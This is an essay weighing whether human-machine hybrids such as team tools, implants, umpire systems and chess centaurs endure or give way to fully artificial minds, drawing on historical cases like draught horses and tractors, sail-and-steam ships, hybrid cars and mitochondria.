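# Human-machine hybrids: a lasting form of intelligence or a stage before fully artificial minds

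## What a human-machine hybrid is and what it would mean for it to last

A human-machine hybrid is a system in which a human brain and a machine both contribute to the same thinking. One example is a doctor reading scans with a program that marks suspicious patches. Another is a paralysed person spelling out sentences through electrodes in the cortex. People have disagreed for decades about whether such hybrids will last. Some think they are a stage, because machines keep improving and brains hardly do, so at some point the human part will only hold the system back and a fully artificial mind (one with no working biological part) will do the job better and more cheaply. Others think at least some hybrids will last, meaning that no later arrangement will displace them, because the human part will keep adding something or because people will have other reasons to keep it.

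Most hybrids today are teams in which a person and a machine stay separate and exchange words, pictures or numbers through a screen. An implanted brain-computer interface connects the two more closely. It records from or stimulates the brain and exchanges signals with a computer, so some information no longer has to pass through the eyes and fingers. A partly replaced brain, in which artificial parts do the work of some of the original tissue, would be closer still, but it is mostly a proposal so far.

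Whether a hybrid lasts may well depend on which kind it is. A team of a person and a program can end as soon as the program does as well alone, because whoever pays for the work can then drop the person. That can't happen to a person with an implant, because the device is there for that person's sake. This kind of hybrid could last as long as its owner liked living with the implant, even if outside machines outperformed it at everything. Gradual replacement means swapping parts of a living brain for artificial parts until none of the original remains. The hybrid then ends when the last biological part goes, even without an outside rival, and philosophers disagree about whether the same person is still there afterwards.

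### Three senses of lasting

A hybrid can last in the sense that removing the person would make its answers worse. It can also last in the sense that the person is worth the cost. Someone who improves results a little may still not be worth their salary if spending the same money on more computing would improve results more. Finally, a hybrid can last because people want to keep the human part, regardless of its effect on results or cost.

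Baseball has a hybrid that fails on results but survives because people choose to keep it. The umpire behind home plate judges every pitch that the batter lets go by, calling a strike if it crossed the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball, North America's top professional league, has backed up the umpire with its Automated Ball-Strike system, or ABS. As MLB (2025) described it, twelve cameras track each pitch, but the umpire still makes the call. A batter, pitcher or catcher who thinks the call is wrong can challenge it by immediately tapping his head, and about 15 seconds later everyone knows where the ball went. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. Over the first season, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, players made 10,557 challenges, a little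 over four a game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls. Players challenge calls they think are wrong, so the 54% doesn't measure the umpires' overall error rate.

Cameras alone would call pitches more accurately, almost by definition. The league defines the strike zone as a rectangle 17 inches wide, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, so the cameras' reading is the right answer apart from measurement error, and full automation would avoid every wrong call that nobody challenges. Full automation and the challenge system cost about the same, because the cameras follow every pitch either way, and when the league tried full automation in the minor leagues it still had umpires there to receive the machine's calls. The league chose the challenge system because people preferred it. Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reported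 an internal league poll of players and field staff in Triple-A, the highest minor league, in which 54% preferred challenges, 38% wanted human umpires only, and 8% wanted the machine to call everything. Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, called the players' preference "a key factor".

A hybrid that survives this way lasts only as long as the people choosing it still prefer it. Defector's *For now ABS makes good theater* called baseball's arrangement a "weird in-between" and asked why the league did not skip the human error and let ABS do all the work. Tennis players could for years challenge line calls much as baseball players now challenge strikes, as Infobae's *Roland Garros y la última resistencia del tenis* (2026) recounts, but most of the professional circuit then handed every line call to the cameras. Armstrong's *You still cannot be serious!* (2025) covers the change at Wimbledon,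 where the organisers replaced all 300 line judges with equipment from Hawk-Eye, which also supplies baseball's system, and kept around 80 assistants on court to support it. Of the four biggest tournaments, only the French Open still has line judges. Its organisers cite tradition and the mark the ball leaves on clay, which the umpire can climb down and inspect.

### Augmentation and complementarity

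Whether a hybrid gets "better results" depends on what it is compared with. Augmentation means that the person and machine together score higher than the person alone (T > H, where T is the team's score and H the person's). Complementarity means that the team scores higher than either the person or the machine alone (T > max(H, A), where A is the machine's score). The two conditions are the same when the person is the stronger partner. When the machine is stronger, complementarity is much harder to reach.

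Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss an experiment in which combining people with a program produced complementarity, which they call "synergy", in one task but not in another. The experimenters kept the interface, the pool of participants and the program's accuracy the same and changed only the task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the program 73%, and the two together 69%. The program raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but a website trying to remove fakes would still have done better using the program alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the program again 73%, and the two together 90%, nine points more than people alone. Since the program was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference more likely came from the people. Vaccaro and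 colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the program at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it.

An enthusiast for hybrids can accurately quote the hotel figures by comparing the hybrid's 69 with the 55 for humans alone, and a sceptic can do the same by comparing it with the 73 for the machine alone. Much of the dispute follows this pattern because studies often find augmentation but seldom complementarity, as *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) observes in a short review of the experiments.

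Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out using the machine alone. Where the machine can be used alone, the results of a hybrid that only augments the human give no reason to keep it. Complementarity is a stronger reason, but it may disappear as the machine improves. The bird team beat a program that was right 73% of the time. Whether the same people, as the weaker partner, could help a team beat a program that was right 95% of the time depends largely on whether they and the program make their mistakes on different cases. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, because they needed scores for the human, the machine and the team, so their review may miss some of the cases most favourable to hybrids.

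### Licklider's interim

The idea that a hybrid might be superb but temporary goes back to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) took as its model the fig tree and the wasp that is its only pollinator. The wasp's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can survive without the other. Licklider hoped for an equally close partnership between people and computers. He had in mind a team rather than an implant, and he asked for shared computers and better memory, programming languages and means of input and output.

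Licklider distinguished this symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from an earlier writer, North, the person supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends his arm or his eye. In the "humanly extended machine", engineers have tried to automate a whole system and fallen short, so people do the jobs that could not be automated. Licklider had seen this in the large computer-centred control systems of his day.

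A humanly extended machine is temporary, since every gap that the engineers close removes a person. It is hard to distinguish symbiosis on the grounds that the person brings strengths of his own, because an engineer sees any human strength as a job that nobody has automated yet. Licklider's own list of human contributions has become dated as such jobs have been automated. He expected people to formulate hypotheses, judge results, and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine. He also expected them to remember that somebody had done relevant work in 1947 and roughly which journal it was in, but people now use search engines for that.

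His evidence for the division of labour came from a study of his own work. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as they were done. He admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate, but the result gave him a reason to expect large gains from a machine that did the clerical work and left the decisions to the person.

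In his summary, Licklider promised a partnership much more effective than "man alone", which is augmentation. He also hoped that it would process data in a way that the machines "we know today" could not approach. This comes close to complementarity, but it compares the partnership only with the machines of 1960. He thought it entirely possible that later machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone, partly, he said, to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. A study group working on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years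 should be the most creative in history.

The interim lasted much longer than the Air Force estimated. In *Licklider 1960*, Andrej Karpathy (2023), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, looked back at the paper and judged that it was right about augmentation lasting a long time, but that the AI programs it cited as signs of rapid progress had been false starts. He thought computers had begun to make progress on general thinking only in about the year before he wrote. This history is a reason to be cautious about predicting either that hybrids will last or that artificial minds will soon replace them. The sixty years of useful partnership happened while the rival technology did not work, so they are weak evidence about what happens once it does.

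Forecasts still span a range almost as wide as Licklider's. In a conversation that Asterisk published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra thought self-sufficient AI, which could carry on without any people, would more likely than not arrive within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives. Their question was different from Licklider's, because machines might outthink every human team and still need people to keep the power on.

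### One interim for each kind of work

Licklider wrote as if all intellectual work would pass through a single interim period. In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), the AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar instead argue that each domain can pass from a human period through a mixed or "cyborg" period into an AI period, and that different domains do so at different times. A commenter on the essay suggested a test, which is to ask how one should divide $1,000 for a project between human labour and AI.

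| Period | Who performs best | Examples given in 2023 | Best use of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People clearly outperform AI | Alignment research, high-level organisational decisions | All or nearly all on people |
| Cyborg | Teams outperform both people alone and AI alone | Visual art, programming, trading | Some on each, even if the price of either changed tenfold |
| AI | AI outperforms people, and adding a person brings nothing or does harm | Chess, go, shogi | All on AI |

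The cyborg period is the same thing as complementarity. The last column gives a way to measure lasting in the cost sense, for instance by tracking the shares of its budget that a trading firm spends on analysts and on AI.

Kulveit and Hadshar allow that some domains might never enter an AI period, and that in others the mixed period could be very short or skipped entirely. By their reckoning, global supply chains have been in a mixed, or "cyborg", period for decades, whereas chess has already passed through its own. Their examples can also date quickly. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still placed programming in the middle stage but said that this stage might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He took the term "centaur phase" from the chess players who choose their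 moves with the help of programs. He was reasoning from chess, and somebody who doubts the forecast would question whether chess is a good guide to programming.

A person can make a strong machine worse, even though a team in which the person approved everything the machine proposed would never score below the machine. According to the same comment under *Cyborg Periods*, only in a very idealised case is the team sure to do at least as well as the machine. Suppose the human advice is much worse than the machine's in 99.9% of cases. To gain anything from the remaining 0.1%, the team has to recognise those cases reliably, and if it cannot, it does best to ignore the person altogether. The hotel reviews were a mild version of this, in which people could have matched the program's 73% by always agreeing with it but did not.

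The periods rank arrangements by how well they perform, not by which ones people choose. By that measure, baseball's strike calls belong in the AI period, even though the umpire is still behind the plate. The comment raises a harder case for the model and leaves it open. Even when AI does all the work better, people may still tell it what they want and whether they like the result. It is unclear whether a system with that much human input is still a hybrid or already belongs to the AI period. Licklider had hedged on the same point, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

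## The horse with an engine, and which real hybrids have lasted

The astronomer Seth Shostak thinks that a brain joined to a computer would be a brief stage on the way to a computer alone. He works at the SETI Institute in California, which looks for signals from other civilisations. In Siduri's *Interview with Seth Shostak* (Pigdog, an online magazine, December 2001), the interviewer was eager for a brain chip. Shostak compared this to putting a six-cylinder engine in a horse. The horse might go faster, but anybody who can build the engine can leave out the horse and build a Ferrari. He used the comparison again in a San Francisco talk in September 2016, which Live Science reported, this time with a four-cylinder engine and a Maserati.

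The argument behind the comparison has four steps, and Shostak set out most of them in the 2001 interview:

1. A brain is a kind of slow computer, so unless there is something magical about it, somebody will eventually find an algorithm that does the same job.
2. People will use the resulting machine to design a better one, and that one to design the next. Brains have no comparable way to improve.
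3. Nobody can safely opt out, because anyone who declines to use the better machine may lose to a rival who uses it.
4. The brain in a hybrid therefore contributes less and less of what the pair can do, while it needs as much looking after as before. At some point a designer gets a better result by starting again without it.

He supported the last step only with the example of the horse and a general rule that hybrid solutions never last very long. His argument depends heavily on that rule, but we can at least test it against history.

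He has been much less definite about dates. *Looking for E.T.?*, a news report on one of his papers, quotes him as predicting that a machine with one person's intelligence would be followed within five years by a successor smarter than all of humanity. In The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, an excerpt from a book by Jaime Green, he allows 30 years. In the 2016 talk, he said it didn't matter whether human-level AI arrived in 2100 or 2250.

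### Why astronomers expect machines

Shostak wants to know where to point a telescope, so dates matter little to him. SETI astronomers have mostly favoured stars whose planets might suit biological life. Shostak thinks that any society that invents radio will invent its machine successors within a few centuries. If so, a society we can hear probably stopped being biological long ago, and biological intelligence is, in his words, "a highly transient prey". He would direct some of the search at places with plenty of energy, such as the regions around black holes, and at very cold dust clouds, where machines could easily shed heat.

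Other people who think about alien intelligence agree. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), lists the astronomer Martin Rees and the historian of astronomy Steven Dick, along with Shostak, as sharing her view that the greatest intelligences in the universe may be "postbiological". Her reasons are mostly about hardware. Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, whereas the transistors in a processor manage billions. The skull and the body's energy supply limit how big a brain can get. Engineers can also copy a program, back it up and modify it. (Schneider doesn't recommend that people join the machines, because she doubts that a person would survive a full merger.)

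Dick (2003) gave the longest version of the argument in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He defined a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood, and he based the idea on three premises. The first is that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, with estimates from 1.7 to 8 billion. The second is that a technological civilisation can last for more than a century, and probably much longer. The third is that over long periods cultural evolution, in which he included technology, overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence. This third premise rests on what he called the intelligence principle, which is close to Shostak's point about rivals and holds that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril".

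Dick admitted that his estimates of how long civilisations last were not rigorously deduced, since humanity is the only example and has had radio for about a century. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf told Green that he could imagine machine intelligence lasting millions of years more easily than biological intelligence, but didn't think a machine era was inevitable. Green objected that Dick equates cultural progress with technological progress, when a society could also advance by getting better at art or at looking after its members.

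Nobody has observed another civilisation. The astronomers extrapolated their picture of alien history from human history, so using it as evidence about the human future would be circular.

Even if they are right about the galaxy, hybrids could still last. Machines travel and copy themselves easily, so they could make up most of the galaxy's intelligence while every home planet kept its hybrids for ever. Dick mentions a similar, older idea from the physicist Frank Tipler, in which self-copying machines colonise the galaxy but the biological species that built them stays in control. An astronomer may also call a stage "brief" when it lasts 10,000 years, which is effectively permanent for a person deciding whether to have an implant. If a civilisation lasted 1.7 billion years and spent 10,000 of them as a partnership of brains and machines, someone who looked at it at a random moment would have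 about six chances in a million of seeing the partnership.

### The horse builds the engine

When Shostak asked why anyone would bother with the horse, the interviewer answered that this horse is building the engine. Shostak moved on to other hybrids without addressing the point, which deserved a better answer. Farmers replaced real horses because they wanted ploughed fields, and a machine could plough without a horse. A horse that designed engines would presumably want things for itself. It would count a faster horse as an improvement and have no use for a Ferrari with no horse in it. Augmentation is therefore enough for a horse that builds its own engine, while a farmer keeps a horse only if there is complementarity. This makes the interviewer's reply a better argument for implants than for teams at work, where the employer, like the farmer, wants the work done.

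The reply doesn't address the point about rivals. Being the builder protects the horse only if it is the only builder or can get all the others to agree. Some horses will build Ferraris anyway, for money or to win a war, and the horses with engines will then have to compete with the Ferraris for fuel and land. People may not remain the builders either, since Shostak expects machines to take over the design of their own successors. Still, if people are the builders, what happens to hybrids depends partly on who owns the machines and what the law lets the owners do with them. The comparison leaves out property and votes, which people have and real horses didn't.

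### The challenge to name a lasting hybrid

Shostak then asked for the name of one technology that was still a hybrid. His example of a failed hybrid was a computer that could run both Apple and PC software. Another participant, listed in the transcript as TCS, called the question disingenuous because a successful hybrid becomes known for its own success. Shostak accepted that people stop thinking of it as a hybrid. The interviewer suggested television, as a cross between radio and moving pictures. Shostak thought television was just radio, and pointed out that its developers hadn't come from the film industry.

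TCS had found a real problem with the evidence. If people rename the successes, the things they still call hybrids will mostly be failures and newcomers, and hybrids will look more fragile than they are. Shostak also made the test harder as he went along by asking for a combination that had stayed roughly "equidistant" between its two parents. Few things would pass that test, and it is hard to see why a hybrid mind should have to. The test for a brain and a computer should be whether both still contribute, even if one does most of the work. By that standard, some hybrids have lasted and others have not.

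### Grain binders and draught horses

American farmers combined horses with engines by mounting the engine on the machine the horses pulled. One such machine, the grain binder, cut wheat and tied it into bundles. A large wheel that rolled along the ground (the bull wheel) drove the cutting and tying parts, so the horses had to power these parts as well as pull the binder, and the parts stopped whenever the horses did. Scientific American's *Attachment for Traction-Operated Implements* (1907) described a small petrol engine that a farmer could clamp to the frame to drive the mechanism. The horses then only had to pull, and the machine could go much faster.

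According to Tuller's *Fairfield or Cushman Engine?*, farmers were already writing to the farm journals about engines they had fitted to their binders when the Cushman company of Nebraska brought out a purpose-built one in 1910. It weighed 190 pounds, soon produced four horsepower, and sold in the tens of thousands. In the very wet season of 1915, Cushman couldn't make enough of them. Gas Engine Magazine's *Our Cushman Engine* gives a first-hand account of a muddy harvest in which the writer's father bolted the bull wheel to a seven-foot plank so that the binder slid along like a sled. The horses pulled the binder, the engine powered the cutting and tying, and the family got its wheat in. The horses and engine were complementary because the engine couldn't pull the binder and the horses couldn't work its mechanism in deep mud.

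The binder engine was used for about 30 years. Small tractors could also pull a binder, and in the 1920s, as the economic historian William J. White describes, International Harvester added a power take-off, a spinning shaft that drives the implement from the tractor's engine. The tractor could then do the work of both the horses and the binder engine. By 1940, Tuller says, nobody wanted a specialised binder engine. Farmers were also starting to replace the binder with the combine harvester, which cuts and threshes in one pass.

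Machines took over the horse's other jobs in the same way, one at a time. White notes that ploughing took about 60% of the power needed to grow wheat, so farmers often kept an extra horse or two just for ploughing, and those horses were the easiest to replace. Early tractors were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so most farmers who bought one kept some horses as well. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traced the change through farm censuses. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules.

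| Share of US farms with | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules only | 53.0% | 38.8% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| Both animals and tractors | 18.6% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Tractors only | 4.5% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

Olmstead and Rhode regard the mixed farm as a stage between the all-horse farm and the all-tractor farm, and the totals support this view. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960, when tractors supplied 97% of the pulling power.

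The mix of horses and tractors on farms looked more stable than it was, because horses got cheaper as tractors improved. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half of what it had been worth in 1915. Tractors also helped to push down crop prices, which made feed cheaper. Anyone who compared running costs in a given year would have found little difference, as many later historians did. Breeders had to think years ahead and reacted much sooner. By the mid-1920s horses accounted for only 15 to 30% of newly added power in most years, though they still made up most of the existing stock. By 1931 breeders were producing about half of the foals needed to replace the animals that died. The average age of a working animal rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Few of the displaced horses went to slaughter, because farmers reduced their numbers by not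 replacing the ones that died.

A profession could decline in the same way. If its members' pay fell as software improved, keeping them on might still seem sensible each year, at least until their wages no longer covered their living costs. The number of people still in the job would then be a misleading sign of the profession's future, and the number training for it would be a better one.

Even the people selling tractors expected farmers to keep some horses. Gas Engine Magazine's *Tractors Get the Nod Over Horses in 1915* (1980) describes a sales book in which International Harvester told farmers they couldn't afford to use horses, but conceded that "some horses will always have to be kept", especially in the corn belt. This was true with the tractors of 1915. But about ten years later the same company brought out the Farmall, whose high clearance and small front wheels let it work between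 the rows, and by 1940 general-purpose tractors of this kind made up 85% of sales. The company had mistaken a weakness of current models for a permanent limit on engines. People can make the same mistake when they list things that only humans can do, as Licklider did in 1960.

Horses survived the end of the partnership. A government count in 1999 found 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States, nearly all kept for recreation. So people, too, might outlive every hybrid they had been part of. Shostak suggested this in 2001 when he said people might become pets, since nobody kills a goldfish for being less intelligent.

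The comparison with horses is less convincing about what the biological part contributes. A horse supplied pulling power, which is measured in the same units whether it comes from oats or petrol, so a farmer could compare prices directly. Feed was also expensive, as draught animals on farms ate the produce of about 22% of the cropland Americans harvested between 1880 and 1920. If thinking is just computing, as Shostak assumes, brains and machines can be compared by price per unit in the same way. People who think hybrids will last generally deny that a person's contribution is all of one kind, or that a machine's output could replace all of it.

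### Ships with sails and steam engines

Ships had both sails and engines for much longer than binders had both horses and engines. The *Savannah* crossed the Atlantic in 1819 mostly under sail, with a steam engine to help. For decades afterwards, coal was the main problem. According to Sea History (1992), a simple steam engine typically burned more than four pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and the coal for a voyage took up space that could have held cargo. Beyond a certain distance, sailing ships therefore moved goods more cheaply. That distance grew as better boilers and pistons got more power from the same coal (The Geography of Transport Systems, *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*). In 1860 there were still seven tons of sailing ship for every ton of steamer, by the rough count in Quivis' *SAIL Versus STEAM (v)*.

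Much of the improvement came from the compound engine, which expanded the steam in two stages and eventually cut fuel use by about half. In 1865 the British Holt line put three steamers with compound engines on the China trade, and they could steam the 8,500 miles from Liverpool to Mauritius without stopping. Sea History (1993) notes that they still carried a full set of sails in case the engine broke down.

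Sails had moved the *Savannah* and saved coal on later steamers, but by then, on the Holt ships, they were a backup in case the engine failed. Once engines were more reliable, shipbuilders could get the same backup from a second engine and propeller, without the masts and the crew to handle them. The Royal Navy began building HMS *Devastation*, its first seagoing battleship without sails, in 1869. Long-distance merchant ships kept some sails for longer. The combination of sail and steam lasted about 70 years and ended at different times on different routes, much as Kulveit and Hadshar expect mixed periods to end at different times in different kinds of work.

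A person who watches an automated system and takes over when it fails has roughly the role that sails had on the Holt ships. Sails were good insurance because calm weather and burst boilers have unrelated causes, so a ship was unlikely to lose wind and steam at once. A human supervisor is useful for the same reason, provided that the person and the machine tend to fail in different situations. Engineers can try to use a second machine as the independent backup instead, as shipbuilders did. But two machines with similar designs and training may well fail together, so human backups have better prospects than sails had.

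Sails have since made a small comeback. In 2023 the commodities company Cargill chartered a bulk carrier, the *Pyxis Ocean*, with two large rigid sails on its deck to save fuel. The engine still provides most of the thrust. It seems that part of a hybrid dropped because of cost can be worth having again when costs change, although it may return in a minor role.

### Hybrid cars

When Shostak issued his challenge, Toyota had been selling the Prius in Japan for four years. The Prius has both a petrol engine and an electric motor. The motor moves the car at low speeds, where a petrol engine is wasteful, and the petrol engine takes over much of the work at higher speeds. When the driver brakes, the motor acts as a generator and charges the battery with energy that would otherwise only heat the brakes. The car uses less fuel than a comparable petrol car and, because it has a petrol engine, doesn't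 need to be plugged in like an electric car.

Nearly 29 years after the Prius went on sale, hybrids are a large part of the market. In the European Union they took about 31% of new registrations in 2024, up from about 26% the year before, according to the European carmakers' association, while battery-electric cars took just under 14%. The association counts "mild" hybrids, in which a small motor assists the engine but can't drive the car by itself. In Norway, where the government taxed petrol cars heavily and exempted electric ones from most of the tax, battery-electric cars took about 89% of new sales in 2024.

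The Norwegian figure suggests how hybrid cars would disappear, if they do. Hybrids have a petrol engine because batteries are heavy, expensive and slow to charge, so as batteries improve, the electric motor can do more of the engine's job. The engine is much less likely to take over the motor's job, since it can't turn the car's motion back into petrol. As with the tractor and the horse, one partner is getting better at the other's work. Norway also shows that a government can speed this up with taxes, and presumably another government could slow it down.

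Business researchers who study such products call them intergenerational hybrids, a name that implies there will be a next generation without the old part. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that companies that built better hybrids of an old and a new technology went on to make better products in the new one, and they suggest that the hybrid is a stepping stone. Companies can also use a hybrid to hold off a new technology. *Blocking and Bridging* examines when they can do this and when they can use the hybrid to move to the new technology, and concludes that either strategy requires introducing the hybrid early.

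If the stepping-stone finding holds for AI, working hybrids will tend to speed up their own replacement. A company that sells a program as an assistant can learn from users' corrections which parts of the job the program can't yet do. Something similar happened with the binder, when engine makers learned what farmers needed partly from farmers' letters about the engines they had rigged up. But a profession that adopted AI early and on its own terms might use the hybrid to delay full automation for a while.

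### Mitochondria

The strongest counterexample to Shostak's rule comes from biology. Almost every human cell contains mitochondria, small bodies that use oxygen to turn food into the chemical fuel the cell runs on. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, some of which began living inside another kind of cell well over a billion years ago. All animals, plants and fungi descend from that partnership, which has lasted a long time even by the standards of Dick's civilisations.

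At first the two partners could presumably have lived apart. Since then the mitochondria have lost most of their genes, many of which have moved into the nucleus of the host cell. Human mitochondria retain only 37 genes, 13 of which code for proteins. The genes for the other thousand or so proteins a mitochondrion uses are in the nucleus. Mitochondria can't live outside the cell, and most human cells need them to survive.

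Natural selection also can't start again from nothing the way Shostak's car designer can. It can only change a living thing through small alterations, and the animal has to survive and breed after each one. An animal born without mitochondria would die long before its descendants could evolve a substitute.

Even so, one known organism has lost its mitochondria completely. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that a species of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had none. It lives where there is hardly any oxygen, so it had little use for their main function. Mitochondria usually also make iron-sulphur clusters, small components that many enzymes need, but the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had picked up genes from other bacteria for making these clusters another way. The lineage could then lose its mitochondria, which shows that even a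 hybrid this old and close can end when one partner's functions are replaced or no longer needed.

Human-machine hybrids differ from mitochondria in ways that mostly favour Shostak's view. Mitochondria pass from mother to child, but every child is born without an implant or a software subscription, so each generation has to form its hybrids again and can decide not to. Engineers can also start from scratch. Most importantly, a cell and its mitochondria depend on each other. A person could come to rely on an AI system so heavily that they could hardly think without it, but this would not keep them in the partnership, because the system would run just as well without them. For now, AI systems do depend on people to build the chips and keep the power on. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about self-sufficient AI was in effect about how long this dependence will last.

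The bacteria that became mitochondria lasted by giving up nearly everything that had made them independent organisms, and the cell's nucleus now largely controls them. If people lasted inside a larger artificial mind in the same way, they might also lose most of their independence.

### Why some hybrids lasted

The hybrids that ended did so when designers found a way for one part to do the other's job more cheaply, not just to do it. Steamers could reach China before it was profitable to send most cargo that way, and early tractors could plough well on farms that still needed horses for weeding. The displaced partner usually had several jobs and lost them one by one, so for years people could point to the jobs that remained. How long this took depended on how fast engineers improved engines, boilers and batteries. AI may improve at a quite different rate, so we can infer very little about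 how long human-AI teams will last from the 30 years of the binder engine or the 70 or so of the sailing steamer.

Each hybrid's fate depended on how easily its parts could be separated. The inventors of the 1907 binder engine made no changes to the binder, and if the engine failed, the farmer could put the chain back on the bull wheel and carry on with horses alone. Farmers could therefore try the engine at little risk and drop it just as easily. Sails were harder to remove from a ship, but an owner could leave them off the next one. Similarly, nobody takes the petrol engine out of a Prius, but its owner can buy an electric car next time. Cells keep the old part in every new generation, except in the rare case where it has already lost all its functions.

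Most of today's teams of people and software can be separated about as easily as the binder and its engine. A brain and its implant are harder to separate, so the danger to that hybrid comes from outside rivals, and only if it has to beat them to survive. Bacteria without mitochondria have lived alongside cells that have them for more than a billion years, because the two live in different ways. Whether people with implants could live alongside fully artificial minds depends on whether they would compete for the same energy, land and work. Shostak's story of the horse and the Ferrari is little help with that question, because the Ferrari has an owner who buys its petrol, so it doesn't have to compete with the horse for fuel.

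## Chess players working with engines, 1998 to 2026

In chess, the person and the machine both work on choosing the next move, and tournament results measure how well they do. The history of farming offers little evidence about partners who both think, because a horse and a motor both supply pulling power. People on both sides of the dispute about hybrids therefore cite chess, as Amodei did in his forecast for programmers.

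### León, 1998

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. He began to wonder what would happen if people and machines "played as partners", as Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, and hoped that together they would reach the highest level of chess ever played. He tried this idea, which he called Advanced Chess, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes a six-game match in which each player had 60 minutes and could consult an engine (a program that calculates and rates chess moves). In the third and fourth games, they could instead consult a database of a million past games.

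Kasparov and Topalov finished level at 3–3, with two wins each and two draws. The Independent, which called the match "rather pointless", said Kasparov won a five-minute play-off. Hartston (1998) reported in *Chess* that Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a match of fast games about a month earlier. The computers may therefore have cancelled much of Kasparov's lead, which would make sense if he had led by calculating better than Topalov. But ten games at different speeds are too few to be sure. The match also couldn't have shown complementarity, since no engine played on its own for comparison. According to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*, León's annual event used this format for five years and then went back to players without computers.

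### Two amateurs with three computers

Freestyle chess dropped the remaining restrictions and let teams use any number of people, programs and books. The first big freestyle tournament took place online in June 2005, with a first prize of $10,000. Strong grandmasters entered with computers. The makers of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, entered two machines, one with 16 processors and one with 32. Both were knocked out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005).

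The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who played as "ZackS". ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, roughly 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should expect to score about three points in a thousand games. Using three ordinary PCs, they beat the team of the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½ to 1½ in the final. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, but he denied it.

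The two men explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man explored different lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. They also looked for moves whose consequences lay further ahead than an engine could search, a limitation programmers call the horizon effect.

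They had done much of the work before the tournament. In the only decisive game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the same website. Opening books rated the position after 15 moves as satisfactory for Black, but Stephen had found a better 16th move in a recent correspondence game, where players have days for each move. When they played it, they had more time on their clock than at the start, because players gained 15 seconds with every move, while Dobrov was down to about 54 of his 60 minutes. At move 23 they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first and chose a queen move instead, because it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

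Kasparov concluded that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers had outweighed both the grandmasters' understanding of chess and their rivals' faster hardware. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces a passage in which he ranked a weak human with a machine and a better process above a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, above a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

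One tournament is weak evidence for such a general lesson. The winners took the final with one win and three draws, and they admitted that they had been close to losing an earlier match. Two years later, a team called ZackS finished 54th out of 112 in the qualifying stage of another freestyle event, with four points from eight games. Perhaps other players had learned to work with engines as well as the 2005 winners did, or better engines had made the winners' method less useful, or the winners had been lucky in 2005.

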